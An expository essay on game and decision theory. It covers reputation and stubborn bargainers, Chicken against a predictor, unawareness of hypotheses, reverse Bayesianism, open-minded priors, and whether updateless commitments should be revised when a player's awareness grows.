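An experimenter can put stubborn types into the game, but outside experiments, a theory of reputation has to assume that someone might really be stubborn. Kreps and Wilson admitted that this assumption was ad hoc and that game theory gives an analyst no way to choose which initial doubts to assume.

Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi proposed an evolutionary answer in 2003. They supposed that normal players' more sophisticated reasoning lowers their payoff, possibly by a tiny amount. In a population of only normal players who divide the good evenly, someone who insisted on 5 units would get the same share without that loss, so stubborn types could spread. Abreu and Sethi showed that a stable population has to contain some stubborn types, and that only certain combinations of types can survive together. This makes a zero probability of stubbornness hard to defend,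 but it does not give the probability that Alice's particular opponent is stubborn.

Stubbornness can also begin during the bargaining. Abreu and Gul describe a model by Shinsuke Kambe in which both sides freely choose their opening demands, but each may then become attached to its own demand and be unable to accept less. When the chance of this is small and similar on both sides, the shares again depend on how patient each side is. A union that has announced a figure to its members could become stubborn this way even if it chose the figure tactically.

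Political leaders may deliberately try to seem irrational. In a 1959 lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness", Daniel Ellsberg argued that a leader who seems mad can make threats that nobody would believe from a sane one, and used Hitler as his main example. But when Roseanne McManus tested the idea across many leaders and disputes in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), she found that a reputation for madness tended to make leaders worse at deterring challenges, and helped in crises only under some conditions.

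One possible reason is that the crazy type in Chicken always dares but never chases a driver who has swerved, so giving way to him saves Alice 9 units for certain. If he crashed into her anyway half the time, giving way would save her only 4.5 units on average. A leader who seems likely to attack regardless of what others do gives them less reason to make concessions, and they may prefer to arm themselves or look for allies.

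### Opponents who see the policy

In all these models, opponents learn about a player only by watching what the player does. The predictor sees Alice's policy, so she cannot make him think she is crazy if she is not. But she does not need to, because if she follows dd, a normal predictor swerves in the first race and she gets the Stackelberg payoff without first crashing twice. He also knows how she would respond to moves he never makes, so a useful policy cannot go unnoticed.

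An updateful Alice is worse off in a series of races if her opponents can predict her. She could crash early to frighten later opponents if they could not see her policy. But if every opponent is a normal predictor, they all know that she would swerve after a dare in the last race, and nothing she does beforehand can make them doubt it. Selten's argument then applies in full, and she gives way every time.

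The predictor can still imitate a crazy type, because Alice does not see his type. Suppose she is going to race the same predictor 100 times, he knows her whole policy, and he moves first in each race. The following totals are calculated from the driving payoffs and are not published results:

| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Her total against a normal predictor | Her total against a crazy predictor |
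|---|---|---|---|
| Always give way to a dare | dares | −100 | −100 |
| Give way after one crash | dares | −109 | −109 |
| Give way after eleven crashes | swerves | 0 | −199 |
| Never give way | swerves | 0 | −1,000 |

If Alice dared at first and gave way once a crash suggested that the predictor was crazy, a normal predictor would crash once, lose 10 units and win the other 99 races. This is much better for him than losing 100 units by always swerving. Alice would do worse than if she had given way from the start.

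If she gives way only after eleven crashes, a normal predictor would lose 110 units by imitating a crazy one, so he swerves every time. This policy is better for her than never giving way if there is any chance that the predictor is crazy, and better than always giving way if that chance is below about 50 percent. It works much like the random threat to dare slightly more than one time in ten, but requires no random device.

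She has to keep to the policy even after the first crash has shown that the predictor is crazy, so the dispute about updating arises here as it did in the single race. Because she is willing to do this, a normal predictor would lose too much by imitating a crazy one.

Bargaining works the same way. An updateful Alice is like a bargainer who has already revealed herself as normal, and by Abreu and Gul's argument she should concede the 6 units almost at once, even if the predictor is very unlikely to be stubborn. Suppose instead that her policy is to hold out for a fixed time and then concede. A normal predictor compares 4 units now with 6 units when she gives up. If both lose 10 percent a year from delay, he prefers to wait only if she will give up within about four years. A policy of holding out slightly longer than that makes him concede immediately.

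Against a stubborn predictor, this policy gets her 4 units after about four years, worth about 2.7 units at the start. It is better than conceding immediately if the chance that he is stubborn is below 60 percent, whereas never conceding is better than conceding immediately only if that chance is below 1/3. This calculation assumes that the predictor can foresee the date she will give up. If she chose the date at random and he could foresee only the probability of each date, he would have to weigh the chance that she would give up soon, as the bargainers do in Abreu and Gul's war of attrition.

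## Hypotheses the player has not conceived of

Alice could weigh normal predictors against crazy ones only because she had thought of both. She might instead start the race without having considered that an opponent could dare no matter what she plans. Economists call this unawareness. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, defines it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Someone who lacks information doesn't know which possibility is true, while someone who is unaware hasn't thought of one of the possibilities.

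### Improbable, impossible and unthought of

Three drivers all expect to meet a normal predictor. The first thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the predictor is crazy. The second has considered crazy predictors and gives them probability zero. The third has never thought of them. All three choose dd, so they behave alike until something unexpected happens.

Suppose each driver races the same opponent several times, and a normal predictor mistakenly dares against dd in 5 percent of races. If the opponent dares every time, the first driver's probability that he is crazy rises to about 2 percent after one race, 29 percent after two and 89 percent after three. The second driver's probability stays at zero, because no evidence can raise a prior of zero, so she will attribute even a hundred dares in a row to mistakes.

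The third driver also blames mistakes, but she has never thought of the crazy type, so she has no probability for it, not even zero. Unlike the second driver, who gave that type zero probability, she could not say how she would act against a crazy predictor, and she would not know which hypothesis to reconsider if she came to doubt her beliefs.

This difference can change what a player does. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) gives an example in which a decision-maker chooses between two policies after hearing an expert's advice. Both want the right policy, and the expert incurs a large loss for recommending the wrong one. The decision-maker expects the first policy to be right, but the expert recommends the second. If she had considered circumstances that favour the second policy and given them probability zero, she can see that only those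 circumstances would explain the advice, so she follows it. If she has never conceived of such circumstances, she can only conclude that the expert is behaving irrationally, and she keeps to the first policy.

### Why updating cannot add a hypothesis

The technical name for the updating that Alice has done so far is conditionalization. Suppose Alice knows of two types of opponent, and thinks that 95 percent are normal and 5 percent are timid drivers who always swerve. Whatever she observes, the rule gives

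P(normal | evidence) + P(timid | evidence) = 1

provided that she gave the evidence a positive probability beforehand. Evidence can move probability from one type to the other, but the two together always keep all of it. If she then thinks of the crazy type, the rule leaves only zero for it. To give it even 2 percent, she must take that 2 percent from the other types, which means setting a new prior over a longer list.

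The rule fails even sooner with a perfect predictor and no timid drivers. If Alice follows dd and believes that every predictor is normal, her probability of seeing a dare is zero. When she sees one, the formula divides zero by zero.

### The impossibility result

Economists usually describe what a person knows with a state space, a set Ω (omega) of states, each of which fully describes one way the world might be. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which the predictor is crazy. K(E) is the set of states in which Alice knows that event E has occurred, and ¬K(E) is the set in which she does not. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that unawareness cannot be modeled in the same way, by adding a set U(E) of states in which she is unaware of E.

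One model that seems to capture unawareness has an absurd implication. In the model, a human intruder would make the dog bark, and a canine intruder would make the cat howl. One night neither animal makes a sound. Sherlock Holmes concludes that nobody came, but Watson draws no conclusion and still considers it possible that there was a human intruder, a canine intruder or no intruder. He does not know that there was a human intruder, and he does not know that he doesn't know it, because he has not ruled out the state in which he would have known. But he is unaware of the human intruder only in the state with no intruder, and he is aware of that possibility. The model therefore implies that he is aware of being unaware of a human intruder.

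To exclude such cases, Dekel and his co-authors require three things of unawareness:

- **Plausibility.** If Alice is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it.
- **KU introspection.** Alice never knows that she is unaware of E. She may know that there are things she has not thought of, but she cannot know that E is one of them.
- **AU introspection.** If Alice is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

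A fourth condition, necessitation, is that Alice always knows Ω, meaning she knows whatever is true in every state. The proof takes four steps. Let E be the event that the predictor is crazy.

1. Suppose that in some state Alice is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of U(E).
2. By plausibility, applied to U(E), she does not know that she does not know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, she never knows U(E). "Alice does not know U(E)" is therefore true in every state, so as an event it is Ω.
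4. Step 2 now implies that she does not know Ω, which contradicts necessitation. So there is no state in which she is unaware of E.

The problem arises in step 3. In a state space, all statements that are true in every state are the same event. "Alice does not know that she is unaware of crazy predictors" is therefore the same event as "either it is raining or it is not", so if she knows the second, she knows the first. But nobody can know the first without having thought of crazy predictors.

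Giving up necessitation does not help much. Dekel and colleagues show that if Alice knows whatever follows from something she knows, then being unaware of even one thing means she knows nothing. They also consider a weaker condition, under which she knows the obvious truths about anything she is aware of, such as that a crazy predictor is a crazy predictor. Even more strangely, this condition implies that anyone unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

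Some papers dispute that the result rules out ordinary state spaces. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that a person who is unaware of something violates necessitation anyway, so it should not count against the model, and proposes a revised version. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that ordinary state spaces may fail for only one of them. The relevant notion for Alice is whether she thinks of the crazy type at all, and Dekel and his co-authors give a good reason why a single space represents this badly. Its states must describe both how the world might be and how Alice thinks it might be. If she has never thought of crazy predictors, the states she considers possible should leave open whether the predictor is crazy, but a state in an ordinary model settles every question.

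### Spaces with different vocabularies

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) avoids the problem by using several state spaces, ordered by how much their states can describe. Two are enough for Alice. The richer space has three states, in which the predictor is normal and swerves, is normal and dares, or is crazy and dares. The poorer space leaves out the predictor's type and has only two states, in which he swerves or dares. Each state in the richer space corresponds to the one in the poorer space where he takes the same action.

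Suppose the predictor is crazy and dares, and Alice still does not think of crazy types. The true state is in the richer space, but the only state she considers possible is "he dares" in the poorer one, where "the predictor is crazy" is neither true nor false. The third step of the proof fails because "Alice does not know that she is unaware of crazy predictors" is true only in the richer space, where it has a meaning. Alice can fail to know it and still know everything that is true throughout her own space.

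Having several spaces also lets one player reason about what another has not thought of. In an example that Heifetz and his co-authors introduced and Schipper's survey retells, a firm's shares are worth $100. The owner knows that a lawsuit might lower their value by $20, while a potential buyer knows that an innovation might raise it by $20. The owner also knows that the buyer has not thought of the lawsuit, and the buyer knows that the owner has not thought of the innovation. If the buyer offers $100, the owner is happy to sell shares that he thinks are worth $80 or $100, and the buyer is happy to get shares that she thinks are worth $100 or $120. Under ordinary uncertainty, the owner would wonder what the buyer knew, and such suspicion can prevent trade. Here he has no reason to be suspicious, because he cannot imagine any good news that she might have.

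### A game with more than one tree

A game in which players move in turn is usually drawn as a tree, with a branch for each possible move. Removing the branches a player has not thought of is not enough to represent her unawareness, as Heifetz and colleagues show with an example about concerts. Two friends would rather go out together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. The Stravinsky lover would most like to hear a Mozart concert in a distant town, but he can get there only if the Bach lover lends him her car. If she lent it, he would go to Mozart, and she would join him and get a payoff of 2. When she refuses, he can infer that she hopes for the 3 she would get if they both heard Bach, so he goes to Bach too.

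Now suppose that the Mozart concert is in their own town, but he has never heard of it and she doesn't mention it. He again misses the concert, but he can infer nothing from her silence because he doesn't know there was anything to mention.

Harsanyi's lottery over types does not solve the problem either, because every player in a game that begins with a lottery understands all the branches, including any with probability zero. Heifetz and his co-authors therefore use a set of game trees. One shows what can really happen, and the others show how the game looks to players who have thought of fewer possibilities. At each point in the real tree, the model specifies which tree the player has in mind and where in it she believes she is.

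A player in such a game who has the smaller tree in mind cannot foresee that her view will grow, so she expects to keep that tree in mind for the rest of the game. Her strategy is therefore a list, drawn up by the modeller, of what she would do in each situation and frame of mind. It cannot be a plan she made at the start, because it includes situations and frames of mind she could not have imagined then.

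### Chicken with two trees

Macé and colleagues apply this method to Alice and the predictor. In the smaller tree every predictor is normal, so it is the game in which dd was clearly best. In the larger tree, chance first decides whether the predictor is normal or crazy. Alice starts with the smaller tree in mind, and seeing the predictor dare makes her think of the crazy type. Her history now has to include what she has thought of as well as what she has seen, which gives three possibilities:

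| History | What Alice sees | Types she has thought of | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | he swerves | normal | whenever he swerves |
| h2 | he dares | normal | never |
| h3 | he dares | normal and crazy | whenever he dares |

At h1 Alice is right that the predictor is normal, but she does not realise he could have been anything else. At h3 she has both trees in mind. The larger is her new view of the game, and the smaller is how she would still see it if he had swerved.

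In an ordinary game, the positions a player considers possible are exactly those in which she would be in the same state of mind. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) points out that this can fail when players are unaware of something. At h1, Alice's real position is in the larger tree, but the only position she considers possible is the matching one in the smaller tree.

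Play never reaches h2, because any dare makes Alice think of the crazy type and so takes her to h3. But h2 has to be in the model because it is part of what Alice believes before the race. When she works out that dd is best, she reasons that the predictor will swerve because she would dare if he dared. In that argument she imagines h2, where he has dared and she still thinks that all predictors are normal. She cannot imagine h3 instead, because she has not yet thought of crazy predictors.

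Her policy now needs three letters, for her actions at h1, h2 and h3. As before, the first can be d:

| Alice's policy | Payoff she expects | Normal predictor | Her payoff against a normal predictor | Her payoff against a crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ddd | 0 | swerves | 0 | −10 |
| dds | 0 | dares | −1 | −1 |
| dsd | −1 | swerves | 0 | −10 |
| dss | −1 | dares | −1 | −1 |

Macé and his co-authors discuss the first two policies, and the same reasoning gives the other two. The second letter of a policy determines what Alice expects, and the third determines what happens. Under both ddd and dds, she starts out sure she will win. But a normal predictor knows that his dare will take her to h3, so he responds only to what she would do there.

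The predictor therefore has to foresee a choice that Alice has never considered. She may sincerely have resolved to dare whatever happens, but she did so when she thought that all predictors were normal. He has to predict whether she would keep that resolution if it occurred to her that he might be crazy. That depends on how likely she would then consider the crazy type, and on whether she would be willing to reconsider a decision after thinking of a new possibility.

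An updateful Alice loses nothing by being unaware. She would swerve after a dare at both h2 and h3, so her policy is dss and she gets −1 against either type, as she would if she had known about both types from the start. Unawareness affects an updateless Alice because her policy rests on a prior that omitted the crazy type.

Macé and his co-authors assume that the predictor is always fully aware. If he too had never thought of crazy types, he would reason from the smaller tree and expect Alice to be at h2 after a dare. Under dds she dares at h2, so he would swerve. If he instead predicted her by running an exact simulation, he would see her swerve and could dare even without understanding why she swerves.

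### What a dare brings to mind

All of this depends on a dare making Alice think of a crazy predictor. She might think of nothing new, in which case she would really be at h2, facing a move she had thought impossible, like the decision-maker who could only conclude that the expert was irrational. Under dds she would dare, and a normal predictor who foresaw this would swerve. By not thinking of the crazy type, Alice would therefore do better against a normal predictor than if she had thought of it and swerved, but she would crash against a crazy one.

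She might also think of a different explanation. In another version of the expert example, the surprising advice makes the decision-maker suspect that the expert's interests are opposed to hers. Her suspicion explains the advice as well as the truth does, but it leads her to reject good advice. Heifetz and colleagues comment that someone who is truly unaware of the right explanation has no particular reason to arrive at it.

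Macé and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Alice, in Chicken, might suspect that her senses deceived her and the predictor really swerved, which would favour daring over swerving. Judging only by her beliefs at that moment, she would dare if she thought the probability that the predictor was really daring was below 1/19, the same threshold as in the ordinary game. Someone who had just watched a car hold its course would rarely be that doubtful.

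A normal predictor who is under no illusion also has a good reason to dare if Alice is inclined to swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, because his dare can make her think of them. Heifetz and his co-authors argue that when an opponent's move makes a player aware of something, she should ask what he was trying to achieve rather than dismiss it as an accident. At h3, Alice should therefore consider that he may have dared to make her think of crazy predictors. Under dds, as under ds, a dare is no evidence that she is facing a crazy predictor, even though it made her aware of that type.

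## Setting a prior for a newly conceived hypothesis

Once a dare has made Alice think of crazy predictors, she has to decide how likely they are. Macé and colleagues hold that she should use the probability she should have given the crazy type before the race, if she had thought of it then. They call a prior open-minded if the player resets it this way whenever she becomes aware of a new possibility. Alice's best policy is ddd if this probability is below 1/10 and dds if it is above.

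### Leaving out the dare

Alice must set her prior that the predictor is crazy without taking the dare into account. Under ddd only a crazy predictor dares, so if she counted the dare as evidence, any prior above zero would rise to certainty and she would swerve. The size of her prior would then make no difference, and she would choose exactly as an updateful driver does.

She may still use anything she knew before the race, such as how often local drivers have refused to swerve. To check that she has left out the dare, she can imagine that a friend had asked her the night before how likely a crazy predictor was. Her prior should be the number she would have given. This is hard to do honestly, because she thought of the crazy type only because of the dare, and under ddd the dare also proves that the type is real.

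### Keeping the old ratios

Conditionalization cannot add a hypothesis, so economists and philosophers have looked for another rule. The best known comes from Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Under their rule, a new hypothesis may take probability from the old ones, but the ratios among the old ones stay the same. If P is the old prior and P⁺ the new one, then for any two old hypotheses A and B that exclude each other

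P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose Alice has thought of two types of opponent and gives probability 0.6 to normal predictors and 0.4 to timid drivers, who always swerve. She then thinks of the crazy type and gives it 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the other two, so normal predictors get 0.48 and timid drivers 0.32, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. The rule has its name because it reverses ordinary updating. If Alice later learned that her opponent was not crazy, conditionalization would take her back to 0.6 and 0.4.

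Karni and Vierø derive the rule from an assumption about choices. In an example with two tickets, one pays 4 units if the opponent is normal and the other pays 6 units if he is timid. If Alice assigns these types probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, she is indifferent between the tickets. Neither ticket pays anything if he is crazy, so thinking of crazy drivers gives her no reason to prefer either one. She can remain indifferent only if the ratio of her probabilities for normal and timid is still 3 to 2.

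The rule also covers a driver who considered the crazy type, gave it probability zero, and then found that she was wrong to rule it out. If a discovery splits an old hypothesis instead of adding a new one, the parts share the old probability. Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) extends the rule to people who have probabilities but do not maximise expected utility. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to eliminate some of the old possibilities.

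None of this determines what probability Alice should give the crazy type. The table compares two answers, both of which keep the old ratio. The expected utilities are calculated from the driving payoffs and are not published results.

| Prior for crazy | Normal | Timid | Dare after a dare | Swerve after a dare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.588 | 0.392 | −0.2 | about −0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.32 | −2 | −0.68 |

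Alice should dare in the first case and swerve in the second. The fixed ratio helps her a little because it sets the threshold. With three normal predictors for every two timid drivers, she should dare if the prior for the crazy type is below 1/16. But the rule doesn't determine whether that prior is above or below 1/16. In the game of Macé and colleagues, Alice starts with only the normal type in mind, so there is no ratio to preserve and the rule allows any prior.

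Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of a new event, but deny that this is a serious limitation, because ordinary Bayesian theory does not supply a prior either and only describes how to update one. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help Alice, whose decision depends on the probability she assigns to the new event.

### When the new hypothesis bears on the old ones

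The ratios are also in dispute. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give several cases where changing them seems reasonable. In one, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then someone suggests they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. The suggestion takes some probability from both old hypotheses, but it also explains away the evidence for an affair, so an affair becomes less likely relative to friendship.

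In another case, you split old possibilities. You are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and you realise that its language may be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose easy language, which you associate with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely, relative to a comedy, than it did before.

Defenders of the rule could reply that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once you have thought of the party, so no old ratio has changed. Steele and Stefánsson answer that this saves the rule by removing most of its interest. Defenders could also say that you already knew about the cinema's owner and should have expected a thriller all along. But you had not thought of difficulty of language, which links the owner to the thriller. Finally, they could divide the change into two steps, one that adds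 the hypothesis and keeps the ratios, and another that revises them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step. Alice does not have to settle this last dispute, because she wants to know which prior she should have had at the outset, and the number of steps she takes to reach it doesn't matter.

A change in the ratios could change what she does. Suppose she realises that if there are crazy drivers about, many other drivers will have met one and become timid. She then lowers her estimate of the share of normal predictors among opponents who are not crazy from 60 percent to 30 percent. Her threat would deter fewer opponents, so the threshold falls from about 6 percent to about 3 percent. If her prior for the crazy type is 5 percent, she should dare under the old ratio but swerve under the new one.

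Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no formal restriction on the rule will rescue it. Her argument compares two cases:

- **The other tenant.** You are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. Someone is singing in the shower, and you give 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob, the only tenant you have thought of. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.
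- **The other tails.** Someone is about to toss a fair coin. You give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, and you assume that the tails side shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead.

In the flat, it seems right to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely, perhaps at 0.4 each, and give the other tenant 0.2. The probability that the singer is a tenant then rises to 0.6. Treating the coin the same way would give 0.4 to heads, 0.4 to tails with the lion and 0.2 to tails with Stonehenge, so you would expect a fair coin to land tails 60 percent of the time. The probability of Stonehenge should come from the lion alone. But the two cases have the same structure and the same initial probabilities, so a rule that depends only on those must treat them alike. A restricted version of the rule that Steele and Stefánsson proposed gives the right answer for the flat and the wrong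 one for the coin.

Mahtani explains this by proposing that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. If you had visited Bob's small flat many times, you would be astonished to learn of another tenant, but you would be only mildly surprised on a first visit to what looks like shared accommodation. She thinks these attitudes, which show in how you would react or bet, determine which probabilities should change.

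Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a different lesson from Mahtani's cases. He distinguishes a change in what a person is aware of from the extension of their beliefs to the new possibilities, and argues that the cases show the need for a theory of how awareness changes before anyone can state a rule for extending beliefs. In a preliminary note, Schipper (2025) describes another way someone may appear to violate reverse Bayesianism. A person who is slightly unsure of her prior has several candidates and uses the one she finds most credible. When she becomes aware of an event, she applies reverse Bayesianism to every candidate and to her confidence in each, and a different candidate may become the most credible.

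For Alice, how much probability the new hypothesis gets matters more than which old hypotheses it comes from. If the probability of crazy drivers comes entirely from normal predictors, as Stonehenge's comes from the lion's, her threshold is 6 percent. If it comes proportionally from normal and timid drivers, her threshold is 6.25 percent.

### Reserving probability for the unknown

Alice might have less trouble fitting in a new hypothesis if she had reserved some probability in advance. In open-minded Bayesianism, which Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn set out in 2016, a reasoner starts with a list of explicit hypotheses and a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of them is true. When the reasoner thinks of a new hypothesis, its probability comes out of the catch-all. If Alice had given 0.9 to normal predictors and 0.1 to the catch-all, she could now give 0.04 to the crazy type and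 leave 0.06 in the catch-all.

Many philosophers distrust catch-alls because it is unclear what a hypothesis with no content predicts. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends them, arguing that becoming aware of a possibility means becoming able to distinguish things one had previously lumped together, which ordinary Bayesian theory can already represent. The probability Alice reserved for the catch-all limits how much she can give to the crazy type, but she still has to decide how much of it to use.

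Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, asked whether someone who reasons like this will eventually find the truth. If an ordinary Bayesian's list of hypotheses includes the true one, her predictions are guaranteed to approach the true probabilities with probability 1. They proved that an open-minded Bayesian has the same guarantee from the moment someone formulates the true hypothesis, provided only finitely many new hypotheses ever arrive. If new hypotheses can keep arriving forever, the guarantee fails in every version Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed.

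A hypothesis made up to fit past data can gain too much weight even if its prior is small. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, and Alice has the correct hypothesis on her list. She sees nine heads and one tail in ten tosses, and the correct hypothesis gives that exact sequence a probability of about 4 percent. Someone now proposes a hypothesis on which the sequence was certain. Even if Alice gives it a prior of only 1/200, its probability after the ten tosses is over 1/10. If such hypotheses keep arriving and mispredict the next toss, they can keep pulling her predictions away from the truth. A limited reserve of prior probability for new hypotheses forces their priors to shrink, but later hypotheses can be fitted to longer sequences, which gives them a larger advantage over the correct one.

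Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is to treat a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the reasoner did. Old evidence then counts neither for nor against it, so it starts with the probability it takes from the reserve. They proved that, with this change and a limited reserve, predictions of the next outcome again approach the truth once the true hypothesis is on the list, however many false ones are added later.

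Alice has to do something similar with the dare. The crazy type fits the dare perfectly because the dare suggested it, and she must set that fit aside. But her reason is different, because Sterkenburg and de Heide want accurate predictions in the long run, while she wants the policy that would have been best before a single race. Their theorem shows that it can be reasonable to disregard evidence a hypothesis was invented to explain, but it does not give her a prior.

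### Where the missing number could come from

Macé and colleagues briefly consider several sources for the number. The simplest is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every hypothesis when there is no reason to favour any of them. They use it only as an unrealistic example, in which Alice gives 1/2 to each of the two types. Its main defect is that the answer depends on how she divides up the possibilities:

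| Types that Alice distinguishes | Prior for crazy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, crazy | 1/2 | dds |
| Normal, timid, crazy | 1/3 | dds |
| Normal, and three kinds of crazy (likes crashing, has bound himself, dares by mistake) | 3/4 | dds |
| Ten kinds of normal, crazy | 1/11 | ddd |

The opponents are the same in the first and last rows, but Alice swerves in one and dares in the other because she has divided normal predictors into more types. Karni and Vierø's rule avoids this problem, since the parts of a hypothesis must share its old probability. Real people may not be so consistent. David Ahn and Haluk Ergin have modelled decision-makers whose probabilities depend on how the possibilities are described, so that the parts of an event can together seem more likely than the event itself did.

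Alice could instead favour simple hypotheses. This might lead her to think that crazy predictors are more common than normal ones, because a driver who always dares is easier to describe than one who works out Alice's policy and chooses the best response to it. But simplicity seems a poor guide to drivers, since a short description of what someone does can leave out a long explanation of how they came to do it. Macé and colleagues add that general principles of this kind will often require more computation than anyone can carry out.

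They find it slightly more realistic for her to consider how her opponents became who they are. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that her opponents learned to drive where stubbornness was rewarded, in which case 30 percent of them are crazy, and that otherwise only 1 percent are. Her prior for the crazy type is then 6.8 percent, and if she considers only normal and crazy types, she should dare. If she raised the 20 percent to 40 percent, her prior would be 12.6 percent and she should swerve.

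This method still requires some judgement because Alice needs a prior for the two backgrounds. But it replaces a question she knows nothing about with questions she may have evidence on, and splitting a type into more kinds does not change the answer. In bargaining, she could ask how many people have a standard of fairness that would make them refuse her demand, and how often people like her opponent have bound themselves before negotiating.

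Mahtani's account suggests that Alice could take a shortcut by asking how surprised she would have been to hear of a crazy predictor, or what odds she would have accepted on meeting one. Her answers would show the attitude she had, but an open-minded prior is the one she should have had, and she may have been too quick to find the idea absurd.

### Whether a prior can be reconstructed

The philosopher Christopher Meacham has developed the idea of an ur-prior, which may explain what it means to say that Alice should have had a certain prior. An ur-prior is a hypothetical starting point that includes none of a person's evidence. At any time, her probabilities should be what she would get by updating the ur-prior on everything she has learned. An ur-prior need not describe anyone's state of mind at any time, so Alice can have one for crazy predictors even though she had never thought of them.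 Meacham's "Binding and Its Consequences" proposes a decision theory in which a person carries out the plan that was best by their initial probabilities. When Alice's awareness grows, her ur-prior changes to cover the new possibility, and her evaluation of a plan may change with it.

An ur-prior is earlier than the prior that Macé and colleagues ask for. Their prior is set at the moment from which Alice judges her policies. In this game that moment is just before the race, so the prior already reflects whatever she had learned about drivers by then.

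Some doubt that she can reconstruct either one. She would need to keep everything she has learned by thinking, including the idea of a crazy predictor, and remove what she has learned by observing, but she may not always be able to separate the two. For instance, her views about how stubborn drivers arise may rest on arguments that she found convincing only because she had met such people. Any updateless player who tries to recover a prior has this difficulty, but it is worse for Alice because she has no earlier opinion about crazy predictors to remember.

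With two types, Alice needs to know only whether her prior should be above or below 1/10. If every reasonable method of setting the prior puts it on the same side, she knows which policy to choose. If the methods disagree, she can average their results, weighted by how much she trusts each method, because her expected utility is −10 times the prior from ddd and −1 from dds whatever the prior is. If she finds estimates of 2 percent and 30 percent equally convincing, the average is 16 percent, so she should swerve.

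High estimates have a large effect on such an average. If Alice gives the principle of indifference a weight of only one-fifth, its answer of 1/2 adds 10 percentage points to the average, and any other estimate above zero pushes the average over the threshold. She will dare only if she is fairly confident that crazy predictors are rare.

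## Keeping or revising a commitment when awareness grows

An open-minded prior matters only if Alice lets it change her plan. When she thought every predictor was normal, she decided to dare whatever happened. A dare has now made her aware of the crazy type. Macé and colleagues compare three rules she could follow at this point.

### Three rules

A closed-minded player ignores the new possibility and keeps her original plan. At h3, a dare has made Alice think of crazy predictors, but a closed-minded Alice acts as if she had never thought of them. She therefore dares, and her full policy is ddd.

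This rule makes her consistent, since she never undoes an earlier decision. But it sometimes doesn't determine what she should do. For example, she may discover during a board game that the rules forbid the move she had planned. Macé and colleagues do not think this matters much, because she could reconsider in such cases or make the permitted move closest to her plan. Their main objection is that the rule ties her to a prior that may have left out something important.

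An ex ante optimal open-minded player reconsiders whenever her awareness grows. She adopts the prior she should have had at the outset and switches to whichever still-available policy is best by that prior. A policy is available if it agrees with everything she has done so far. Alice has not yet made a move when she reaches h3, so all her policies are available. If she had already paid a mechanic to lock her steering, she could no longer choose a policy that involves swerving.

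An unexploitable open-minded player also reconsiders, unless doing so would let an opponent exploit her. In that case she accepts only policies she found acceptable before her awareness grew.

At h3, Alice's expected utility is −10p from ddd and −1 from dds, where p is her new prior for the crazy type. The three rules then give these results:

| Prior for crazy | ddd | dds | Closed-minded | Ex ante optimal | Unexploitable |
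|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 | ddd | ddd | ddd |
| 0.3 | −3 | −1 | ddd | dds | ddd |

The closed-minded and unexploitable rules agree here, but they can differ if no opponent caused the growth in awareness. Suppose Alice hears about crazy drivers on the radio before the race and gives them a prior of 0.3. Since no predictor's dare made her think of them, the unexploitable rule allows her to revise her plan and swerve after a dare, while a closed-minded Alice would still dare.

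### How a normal predictor takes advantage

If Alice's prior is 0.3 and she follows the ex ante optimal rule, a normal predictor foresees dds. He dares so that she will think of a type of opponent that he is not, and swerve.

Macé and colleagues call a player exploitable if the rule by which she chooses policies allows this to happen for some priors and some type of opponent. Two conditions have to hold:

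- The opponent's best policy makes her aware of something new.
- Against that type of opponent, the policy she now considers best gives her strictly less than the policy she considered best before. She judges both from her new awareness state.

Both conditions hold here. The normal predictor's best policy is to dare, which makes Alice think of the crazy type. Against him, dds gives her −1, while ddd would have given her 0.

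Suppose she races 1,000 drivers, 300 of them crazy. With dds she gives way to all of them and loses 1,000 units, 700 of them to normal predictors who are exploiting her. With ddd she would lose nothing to the normal predictors, but she would crash into all 300 crazy drivers and lose 3,000 units. Switching from dds to ddd would therefore save her 700 units against the normal predictors but make her lose 2,700 more against the crazy drivers.

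### Why the two aims conflict

Players have reason to be updateless because it gives them the best expected results under their prior and makes them hard to exploit. If a player knows every possibility from the start, they can at least weigh both aims in a single calculation. When awareness can grow, the two aims may require different policies.

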